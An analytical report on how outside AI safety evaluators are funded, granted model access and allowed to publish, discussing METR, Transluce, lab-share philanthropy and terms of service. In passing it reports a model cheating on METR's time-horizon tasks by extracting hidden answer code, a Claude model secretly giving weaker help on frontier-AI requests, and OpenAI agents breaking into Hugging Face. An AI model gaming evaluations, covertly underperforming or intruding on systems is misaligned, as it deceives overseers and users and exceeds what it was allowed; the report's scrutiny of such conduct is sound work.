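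Those people will answer to Anthropic, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike an American private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that the company keeps control of the decisions and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has said that it will report on the fund's activities and that none of the equity will go to lobbying or politics. It says it chose this structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving.

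Outside safety researchers may receive little of this money. Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of what the fund might address is AI's effect on jobs, a subject to which it had already committed $200 million. The fund could also make large donations to ordinary nonprofits. An evaluator that received one would clearly be taking a lab's money.

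### How much has reached AI safety

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings. Only one of the two companies appears to meet that condition. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year, based on the valuations of the leading American AI companies. The two estimates are close, but both depend heavily on the same share prices.

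Both also cover every cause a donor might choose. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, mostly to fields other than AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts its AI safety funding at $336 million, which is about 4 per cent of the total if that figure is right. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. The AI boom is already changing budgets, but the clearest case so far is in global health.

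If 4 per cent of Berger's $40 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.6 billion a year, nearly 18 times what its four main outside funders gave in 2023. Half of one per cent, or $200 million a year, would be enough to push the independent share of grants below its 2023 level, which happens once the new money exceeds $190 million a year. Two per cent would be enough even if the British institute's own budget were counted as independent funding.

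The sums known to have arrived are far smaller. The largest grant that Stan describes is $36 million from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, more than 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. Coefficient Giving's donors are a couple who invested in Anthropic, but their fortune began with Facebook, and outsiders can't tell how much of the grant, if any, came from Anthropic shares. OpenAI later brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

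Governments, older fortunes and Facebook shares still fund much of the independent scrutiny of frontier AI at the end of 2026, so Stan overstates how far it is turning into a "derivative" of the labs' valuations. The claim is more plausible as a forecast. Berger expects many other donors to appear alongside Coefficient Giving, which would make the field less reliant on one foundation. But if the new donors all hold Anthropic shares, a bad year for Anthropic would hurt them all at once.

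The field has faced a similar problem before, when FTX's bankruptcy wiped out grants that many groups had expected. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But an organisation with 20 donors could still depend on one company's share price if the donors' money all came from shares in that company.

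### Transluce and METR

Two evaluators have made opposite choices about whether to accept money from lab staff. Transluce accepts it, and in 2025 received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing directly from the companies. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put any area of research off limits.

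Transluce also holds no shares in AI developers and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. When it publishes an evaluation, it discloses funding from the developer, the developer's close competitors, and employees of either. Disclosing competitors' funding is sensible because an evaluator with many Anthropic donors could as easily be too hard on OpenAI as too soft on Anthropic. These rules are meant to satisfy AEF-1, a December 2025 standard for independent evaluations.

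The 38 per cent would exclude gifts from wealthy former employees, because Transluce counts a donor as an employee only if the person worked for a developer at the time of the gift. It may also include gifts from salaries, since "personal holdings" can include cash, and those gifts do not shrink when the shares fall. Transluce says it received nothing directly from developers, but a company match could still have reached it through a donor-advised fund.

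METR once accepted limited gifts from lab employees but now accepts none. The ban, set out in METR's *Why donate?*, also covers grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds. METR therefore cannot accept any of the Anthropic co-founders' $112 billion while they work at the company.

The refusal leaves METR with less money for hiring. While the earlier rule was in force, METR's *FYI*, an appeal for donations, said that hiring was the main limit on its research and that fundraising limited hiring, because METR had to compete with "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. METR now turns down donations from the people who receive that pay, but it can give a simple answer when asked whether lab employees fund it.

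Transluce discloses more about amounts than METR does. The best policy would probably combine METR's published list with Transluce's percentages. Neither reports how much of its foundation income comes from funders that hold lab shares.

### What a fall in the share price would do

A simple formula gives a rough measure of that missing part:

E = a + b × s

*a* is the fraction of an evaluator's income that comes from lab employees, *b* is the fraction that comes from foundations, and *s* is the fraction of those foundations' assets held in lab shares. *E* is the fraction of the evaluator's income exposed to the labs' share prices. For Transluce, *a* is 0.38, counting all of the employees' gifts as lab-equity money. The values of *b* and *s* below are assumptions, since Transluce publishes neither. The last column also assumes that donors cut their gifts in proportion to their losses.

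| Case | b | s | E | Fall in income if lab shares halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations hold no lab shares | 0.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 19% |
| A quarter of foundation assets in lab shares | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Half of foundation assets in lab shares | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 29% |
| All other income from foundations that hold only lab shares | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

In the second case, an evaluator with a $10 million budget would lose $2.4 million when the shares halved. Most nonprofits would have to lay off staff after a loss that size, but they would not necessarily close. If only Anthropic's price halved, and the foundations' lab shares were all in Anthropic, the loss would be $2.1 million. Real donors would react less predictably. A foundation can draw on its reserves to keep its promises, while an employee who suddenly feels poorer may stop giving altogether.

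Exposure can also change without anyone deciding to change it. After the fall in the second case, *E* drops from 0.48 to 0.32 because only the lab-linked gifts have shrunk. If the shares doubled in value instead, *E* would rise to 0.65. An evaluator can therefore become much more dependent on lab wealth when share prices rise, even if it gains no new donors.

For METR, *a* is zero, so its exposure is *b* × *s*. Even if all its funding came from foundations, those foundations would need to hold 38 per cent of their assets in lab shares for its exposure to match Transluce's minimum. That seems unlikely, since its donors include Pew and Packard.

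*E* measures financial exposure, not bias. An evaluator may publish a harsh report despite a high score, or soften one to keep its access to models even with a score of zero. The formula also treats gifts already received the same as gifts hoped for next year.

### Does a charity in between cut the tie?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks scores of this kind miss the point. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) responds to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, which asked frontier companies to rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". He charts the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the Forum's members. He finds a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all of them.

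Bak-Coleman's test of independence, taken from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. METR asks its staff to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the same question to the funders. He asks readers to imagine an evaluator of BP and Shell that depended on grants from a charity funded by oil money, and doubts that passing the money through a charity would reassure anyone.

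He also anticipates the objection that some investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former lab employees have sold their shares. He replies that individual actions and intentions do not change the structure. He adds that the public has to find the oversight legitimate as well as accurate, and it might not do so even if the evaluator is scrupulously fair.

The argument is strongest where the charity still holds the shares, and much weaker where it sold them long ago. A charity that holds shares has a grant budget that depends on the company's success, so it has a reason to dislike bad news about the company even if its trustees don't profit personally. A climate researcher with a grant from Pew, whose fortune came from oil, would face less suspicion than one whose funder still owned Shell, because the second funder's budget would still depend on Shell's profits.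 Bak-Coleman's case rests on the existence of ties more than their size, so it does little to distinguish a small grant made years ago from one that supplied a third of the recipient's income last year.

The usual defence, that gifts are unrestricted and donors have no editorial control, answers only part of his complaint. Under those terms, a donor cannot direct a project or block a paper but can still decline to give again, and an evaluator's managers will know this. Transluce seems to accept this in its own policy, since it discloses the employees' share of its revenue even though all those gifts were unrestricted.

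### The "Anthropic network"

Critics on the American political right made a harsher version of the charge in September 2026. On 14 September Bass called for Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". Three days later the Washington Examiner published an investigation by Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Olson reported that by October the Trump White House had sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former White House official was circulating a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compared how morally bad the deaths of an adult and an infant are.

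Bass says that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio and that Good Ventures funds nearly all of the groups in the network. He argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, because the groups that fund METR would collapse if Anthropic did. He says, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He also says that the same funders support the Tarbell Center, which places articles about AI risk in national publications, and that these articles create demand for the regulation METR would help carry out.

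The link from Good Ventures to METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR takes no money from AI companies, and Coefficient Giving is not on its current list of donors, so the payroll claim is false according to the public record. But some of METR's money does come from donors with a stake in Anthropic, such as Jaan Tallinn.

Bass's theory also doesn't predict which way METR will lean, which makes it much less useful. He argues that METR must protect Anthropic because METR's funders need the company to grow, but also that alarming claims about AI help Anthropic by generating hype and inviting regulation that suits it. A reassuring report on a Claude model would fit the first argument and a frightening one would fit the second, so no report METR could write would count against the theory.

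One could also reply that the critics have industry backers of their own, since some AI companies and investors would gain from weaker oversight. That claim would need evidence about each critic. Industry funding would be a fair reason to check Bass's figures carefully, but the Moskovitz stake would exist regardless of who funded Bass.

Divestment is the better answer, and Anthropic's listing has made it much easier. A charity with Anthropic shares can now sell them on an exchange, once any restrictions end, and put the proceeds into assets unrelated to AI. The charity's *s* in the formula above would then fall to zero, and a drop in Anthropic's share price would no longer threaten its grantees. The money would still have come from Anthropic, so Bak-Coleman's worry about appearances would not go away entirely.

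However, a funder that expects AI companies to keep growing has a financial reason not to sell its shares. By Bass's figures, the Moskovitz stake grew about fifteenfold between early 2025 and mid-2026. A charity that had sold that stake in early 2025 to protect its grantees' independence would have given up more than $7 billion in future grants.

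## Access to models and computing power

Researchers who want to study Anthropic's newest Claude model can only get it from Anthropic, whereas a charity can sell its Anthropic shares and keep funding the same research. How much this reliance matters depends on how often safety research needs a lab's newest model and how much of the model's internal workings researchers need to examine.

### Levels of access

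Most researchers start with the public interface, where they send a model questions and read its answers like any other customer. Free tokens, which labs give to some researchers and to evaluators such as METR, pay for more of the same. They don't reveal anything that a paying customer can't see. Other kinds of access make different research possible:

| Level of access | What a researcher can do with it | Who can end it |
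|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Measure how the released product behaves, safeguards included | The lab, by closing the account |
| Free tokens | Run the same tests on more tasks, or more often | The lab, by not renewing them |
| Visible reasoning | Read the model's working, to tell a refusal from a lack of ability | The lab, by hiding or summarising it |
| Version without refusal training | Measure dangerous abilities that the released model declines to show | The lab |
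| Checkpoints | Find out when in training a behaviour appeared | The lab |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out hidden abilities, or train in a flaw and try to detect it | The lab |
| Full weights | Trace and alter the model's internal activity | Nobody, after a download; the lab, if the weights stay on its servers |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to visible reasoning, checkpoints and model versions without refusal training as black-box, because the researcher still only sends inputs and reads outputs. It classifies fine-tuning as grey-box access. "Black-box" can therefore describe access to either a product anyone can buy or an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

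Evaluators also need enough time with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, which is rarely long enough to design a new test or repeat a failed one.

Labs have legitimate reasons to limit the deeper levels of access. An evaluator could misuse a version without refusal training to plan a cyberattack, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think labs could manage most of these risks by letting researchers run white-box experiments through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers. That would improve the research, but the lab could still end access at any time.

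In early 2026, most third-party evaluations still relied on only black-box access to models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Casper and colleagues had found roughly the same two years earlier.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

The frontier labs have long argued that important safety research requires access to the most capable models. In 2023 Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, outsiders can do little important safety research without a lab's permission. Critics reply that the argument is convenient for companies that profit from building stronger models.

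An analysis from September 2026 tests the claim on 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of technical safety research. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each one's central result depended on frontier models, using the text, the publication date, the models in the study and the best model available at the time. It scored 477 of them and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

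A paper that used a frontier model got the top score only if there was evidence that weaker models could not have established the result.

| Score | Meaning | Share of scored papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result does not depend on access to any AI model | 12.4% (59) | Formal definitions of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models are enough | 52.0% (248) | A training method against unforeseen failures, tested on the small open model Llama-2-7B |
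| 3 | Stronger models help, but weaker ones also show the central result | 32.9% (157) | Tests of whether models blackmail people in simulated workplaces |
| 4 | Only a frontier model can establish the result | 2.7% (13) | OpenAI's work on teaching its o1 model to reason about safety rules before it answers |

In total, 64.4 per cent of the scored work (the first two rows combined) needed neither a frontier model nor help from a stronger model.

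Influential papers relied more on strong models. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 7.3 per cent needed a frontier model and another 47.9 per cent benefited from stronger models. The remaining 44.8 per cent needed neither.

The labs also produce a disproportionate share of the influential work. At least one frontier lab was involved in 36.3 per cent of the papers whose authors' affiliations were known, but in 52.0 per cent of the highly cited ones. Better access may explain some of this. However, labs also have famous names, large audiences and enough money to hire excellent researchers, which would bring citations anyway. 47.3 per cent of the labs' papers needed neither a frontier model nor a stronger one. Only nine papers from the labs and three from elsewhere got the top score.

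The share of frontier-dependent papers fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025. This is weak evidence of a move away from the labs because it rests on very few papers, with five out of 268 in 2025 and at most eight in all the earlier years together. A larger change had already happened by 2023, when the share of work in the two lowest categories dropped to 61.3 per cent, from 88.0 per cent in 2019–2022. Chat models had become good enough to experiment on, and many researchers started using them. The share of work in the two lowest categories has stayed between 61 and 65 per cent since then.

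The labels are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. The other five differed by one point, and the classifier gave the higher score in four of them, so the 32.9 per cent is probably too high. None of the ten papers had the top score, so the check didn't test the accuracy of the 2.7 per cent. With a category this rare, about three in four random samples of ten would contain no examples. More reassuringly, when the author reworded the instructions to favour the labs' view, the classifier still gave the top score to only 5 of 100 papers.

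When a safety method scores better on a stronger model, the higher score may only reflect the model's greater general abilities. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post, reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were highly correlated with those abilities.

The more serious problem is that the dataset contains only published research. It misses unpublished work inside the labs, where frontier-dependent research is most likely to be, and experiments that outsiders never tried because they could not get a checkpoint or a version without refusal training. People with little access will mostly write papers that don't need it. The 2.7 per cent is good evidence that researchers can do a lot without the labs' best models, but weak evidence about how much more they could do with them.

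The scale also doesn't measure how often researchers rely on a lab in practice. Of the 330 papers in the analysis's comparison of open and closed models, about 74 per cent used at least one closed model, usually alongside open ones. Many of these researchers could have managed without it, but losing an account halfway through a project would still have delayed them. The scale counts older closed models as non-frontier, although a lab can withdraw them as easily as new ones. The analysis also used a closed model as its classifier.

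On this evidence, the labs' claim is wrong about most published safety research. It is much more plausible for a few kinds of work.

### Theory, interpretability and evaluation

All 43 papers on theory and the foundations of agency scored 1 or 2, because a proof about when an agent can game its reward holds no matter which models exist.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They typically record its internal activity as it processes text, guess what a pattern in that activity represents, and then alter the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. They need the weights to do this, but not the most capable model, so a modest open-weight model is more useful to them than a public interface to the best closed one. In the analysis, 86.5 per cent of the 104 interpretability papers scored 1 or 2. Findings from a small model may not hold in a much larger one,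 however, and if the larger model is closed, only the lab can check or let others check.

Evaluation is different because the model itself is the subject of the research. Testing another company's model can't show whether Claude's safeguards work. Evaluation was the only subfield in which most papers, 62.5 per cent, got a score of 3.

Research on control and monitoring had the largest share of frontier-dependent papers, at 8.9 per cent. Control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model is actively working against them. If the model used in a test is too weak to resist much, even an ineffective safeguard will pass.

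Control researchers need a capable model to act as the adversary, but it doesn't matter much which company made it, so they can often use a strong open-weight model. An evaluator who has to report on a particular closed model can't substitute another one.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Even where an open-weight model is adequate, it is usually some months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

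The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. These figures don't show a steady trend.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the release of an earlier Moonshot model had cut the general gap to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine.

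The choice of test makes a large difference. According to *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison from May 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions may leak into the training data. Amazon (2026) reported scores for Ergo that show how much the picture can vary:

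| Test (score out of 100) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's own unpublished tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The open models came out ahead on the first test but far behind on the other two. Amazon has an incentive to make Ergo look good, so its admission that closed models are about 15 to 20 points ahead on Amazon's own tasks is fairly credible. For a safety researcher doing unfamiliar work, an open model will probably be further behind than the general index suggests.

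Besides having available weights, an open model can be useful for some experiments because it doesn't refuse dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given. This is worrying for the public, but it lets researchers measure the model's dangerous abilities without asking the developer for a special version. It also makes GLM-5.2 a poor substitute for a closed model for research on safeguards.

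Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributes this partly to their low prices and fast progress. Other makers include Amazon in the United States and Mistral in France. A researcher who moves from Anthropic's Claude to Moonshot's Kimi is free of Anthropic's control over the experiment but relies on Moonshot to release the next version. If Moonshot and a few other companies stopped releasing new weights, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones would start to grow again, and safety researchers could do little about it.

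### Credits and public computers

Researchers can download the weights for free but have to pay for the computing power to run them. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these need 1.1 terabytes of memory, or at least two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Training all of the parameters further commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or nearly 18 terabytes, which would require 28 such servers. Researchers can avoid most of this additional memory use by training a small set of added parameters instead, or by choosing a smaller model.

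Public computing programmes can supply the computing power for this kind of work. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and credits donated by companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, fully open since July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Sixteen of them, about 0.3 per cent, would have enough memory to hold Ergo.

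Researchers cannot run closed models on public computers, because the labs do not release the weights. Public computing power therefore makes researchers less dependent on the labs only if there is a good open-weight model to run on it. Credits donated by a lab do not reduce this dependence.

The labs also run their own credit schemes for researchers. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of credits, which are valid for a year and only for its public models, and reviews applications every three months. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the scheme to people at universities and other research organisations, including nonprofits, so unaffiliated researchers cannot apply. Running an agent once on each of 200 tasks, at $5 a run, would use up the maximum grant.

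Anthropic has given selected safety researchers special access since 2022, before Claude was on sale, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. By 2025 it had a broader scheme that gave free credits for safety and alignment research but excluded non-public models. It kept other kinds of access for what it called "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". More researchers could therefore get help from the company, but most of them got only a discount on the public product.

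Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, offers scientists who use Claude in their own fields up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times OpenAI's limit for research on responsible AI. The two schemes have different purposes, but OpenAI's grants are small compared with what another lab is willing to give away.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues called the labs' access schemes an inadequate substitute for independent access. They objected that the schemes represented too little of the research community, had too little funding and lacked independence. Most of that criticism still applies to the schemes of 2025 and 2026, because a lab still picks the recipients and can stop paying.

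### Terms of service and the safe-harbor proposal

Researchers with credits must follow the same rules as other users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans users from deliberately bypassing Claude's safeguards "without prior authorization from Anthropic". This includes jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model produces something its safeguards should block. The policy also bans using Claude's outputs to train another AI model without authorisation.

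Safety researchers commonly jailbreak models and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Jailbreaking is the obvious way to test whether a safeguard works. Training on a larger model's outputs can produce a rough copy with internals that researchers can study.

Anthropic can act on a suspected breach without proving it. It may warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy tracker ConductAtlas dates this wording to 12 November 2026 and notes that the earlier version did not mention warnings. Anthropic can still close an account without warning the user first.

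OpenAI's rules have a similar effect. Its FAQ for researchers includes a question from someone who thinks their research got them banned, which suggests that such bans happen but doesn't show how often. OpenAI answers that it supports responsible safety research, that researchers must still follow its usage policy, and that anyone suspended in error can appeal through the help centre. An appeal may restore the account, but the researcher can't use it in the meantime.

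The best-known proposal for reform is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments:

- A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, as long as the researcher followed established practices for disclosing security flaws.
- A technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account termination.

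The protection would cover research into any flaw, including every kind of harmful output that a company's terms currently prohibit. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting it in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven developers' policies and found that companies often protected people who looked for security flaws, but few gave real protection to people who looked for safety flaws. Researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security.

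Under Anthropic's policy of November 2026, the company decides beforehand who may test. A safe harbor would instead let researchers start testing without permission and protect them if they behaved responsibly.

Prior approval helps labs tell researchers from criminals, whose attempts to extract bomb-making instructions look much the same. A lab that waits to find out which it is dealing with may act too late. But prior approval also lets a company choose who examines its product, and the company could turn down a capable critic without giving a reason. As a possible compromise, a university or another independent body could vet researchers, and the labs could agree to accept its decisions.

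### Models that labs hold back

By late 2026 some of the most useful access was not on general sale. Anthropic blocked professional biology and drug development queries on its Claude Fable models because of their potential for misuse, and limited biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models. It was also working with the US government to give selected life scientists access to its restricted Mythos models, and had enrolled the first of them by August. Anthropic says its science credits include neither access to non-public models nor an exemption from its usage policy, so they do not remove these limits.

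Anthropic lets security researchers apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme. According to its *Real-time cyber safeguards* page, participants must generally let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and by default they may only do internal work, such as testing their own organisation's code. Outside work requires a separate application. These are reasonable precautions against hackers, but they would also let Anthropic see an outside evaluator's tests and end them.

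Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over withholding Mythos moot, because attackers would soon have similar tools anyway. If so, there is also less reason to keep such models from safety researchers. The argument is only partly convincing, because open models were still about half a year behind on cybersecurity in October, which gives defenders time to fix flaws. Researchers without special access must also wait that long to study comparable abilities in a model of their own. Raschka's figures may understate the wait, since they are measured from the public release of closed models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

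In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would deliberately give less effective help with some requests related to frontier AI development, without telling the user. This could make research less accurate as well as restrict access to it. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Fable's limits on biology and cybersecurity, by contrast, openly switched the user to a weaker model.

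That share is tiny, but it could include the requests a safety researcher would make to measure how well Fable can do AI research. The researcher would have got a score that was too low, with no sign that anything was wrong. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether. Researchers can now discard the affected results, but they still need Anthropic's help to measure what Fable can do without the restriction.

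## How outside evaluators are paid, admitted and allowed to publish

Labs run most of the safety tests they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations from 75 system cards, the documents that labs publish about their models, and finds that 68 per cent were internal. There are few outside evaluators, and the same ones recur across labs. Some receive funding from a developer whose models they help test. Even an evaluator that takes no such money needs a lab's consent at almost every stage of testing an unreleased model.

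### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June. METR describes the terms of the work unusually clearly, so the summary is a good illustration of what a company controls in an outside evaluation.

The company first decides whether to have an outside evaluation. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves that judgment to the firms. OpenAI could have turned METR away, picked another evaluator, or sent the invitation too late for a proper test.

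METR then worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. A company can delay an evaluation by negotiating such an agreement slowly, and the evaluator may need its own lawyers. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements for a larger project with four labs.

Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff can say in public. Under METR's policy of February 2026, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may point out a specific gap in a lab's safety policy if public information supports the point. Outside official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as that no lab has a model close to doing a certain task. This is sensible because such a statement from someone who has seen unreleased models would reveal what those models can do. It also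 means some of the best-informed people outside the labs have to be careful in public debates about the labs.

OpenAI then gave METR the final checkpoint of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to running the model as a coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was much better access than METR had to GPT-4 in 2023. But METR's list of what it received does not include fine-tuning, and OpenAI could have refused to share any item on it.

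The company has the least control over the testing itself, although it can still close the account or set a short deadline. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

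METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly on the long-term trend and partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which the company had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR was free to publish only the parts that relied on public information. A slow review could have done nearly as much damage as a refusal, because an evaluation that appears long after a launch cannot influence it, though METR doesn't report any such delay.

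The deletions from these reports can be minor. Lucas Sato of METR listed what OpenAI removed in one review, including some longer extracts of a model's reasoning and some details of a checklist. Sato said that none of it affected METR's conclusions, and that such a review is reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight.

METR's summary includes the same warning, that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". Barnes had said much the same in 2024. Over the next two years, METR's access improved a lot, but its right to publish barely changed.

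### Four ways to pay for the work

METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from lab employees, but it accepts free tokens. In a six-day inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR used credits that it valued at about $400,000, or about 5 per cent of its spending in an earlier year.

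METR could probably afford to buy them. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to pay for more than 170 inquiries of that size. But METR could not have bought the model's raw reasoning, or the very high usage limits that OpenAI granted for the inquiry, at any price.

What an evaluator uses free tokens for matters more than their price. It gains little from tokens it uses to test the donor's model. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money. Barnes has listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, noting that several labs gave it free access even when it wasn't doing an evaluation. METR put a price on the tokens for the OpenAI inquiry, and it could easily do the same for all the free tokens it receives in a year.

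Redwood Research relies on philanthropic funding, such as the Coefficient Giving grant that Stan reported, so AI labs have little direct financial influence over it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also sells a monitoring product. Sales can make an evaluator less dependent on donors, but they create other conflicts of interest. An evaluator has a reason to please any lab that buys its product, and when it sells to other businesses, it benefits from their worries about what AI agents might do. This is not evidence that Apollo has slanted a result, but it is a good reason to publish a list of large customers.

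Some critics would prefer evaluation to be more commercial. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, suggests that evaluators should become more strictly for-profit and less mission-driven, and that governments and civil society should hire them and direct their work. The people who sell evaluations would then no longer be the ones arguing for laws that require them. Leicht also thinks the current system rewards dramatic findings about what a new model can do, because they attract attention from the press and on social media. If so, evaluators face pressure both to alarm the public and to please the labs, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

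### FrontierMath

Epoch AI gets most of its known income from grants but also takes commissions, one of which caused the field's best-known dispute about disclosure. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only after that announcement.

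OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to disclose it. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

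There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But people who saw the 25 per cent figure in December could not take the arrangement into account, because hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew about it. The secrecy did more harm than the money, because the same commission would probably have caused little trouble if Epoch had named its sponsor in November.

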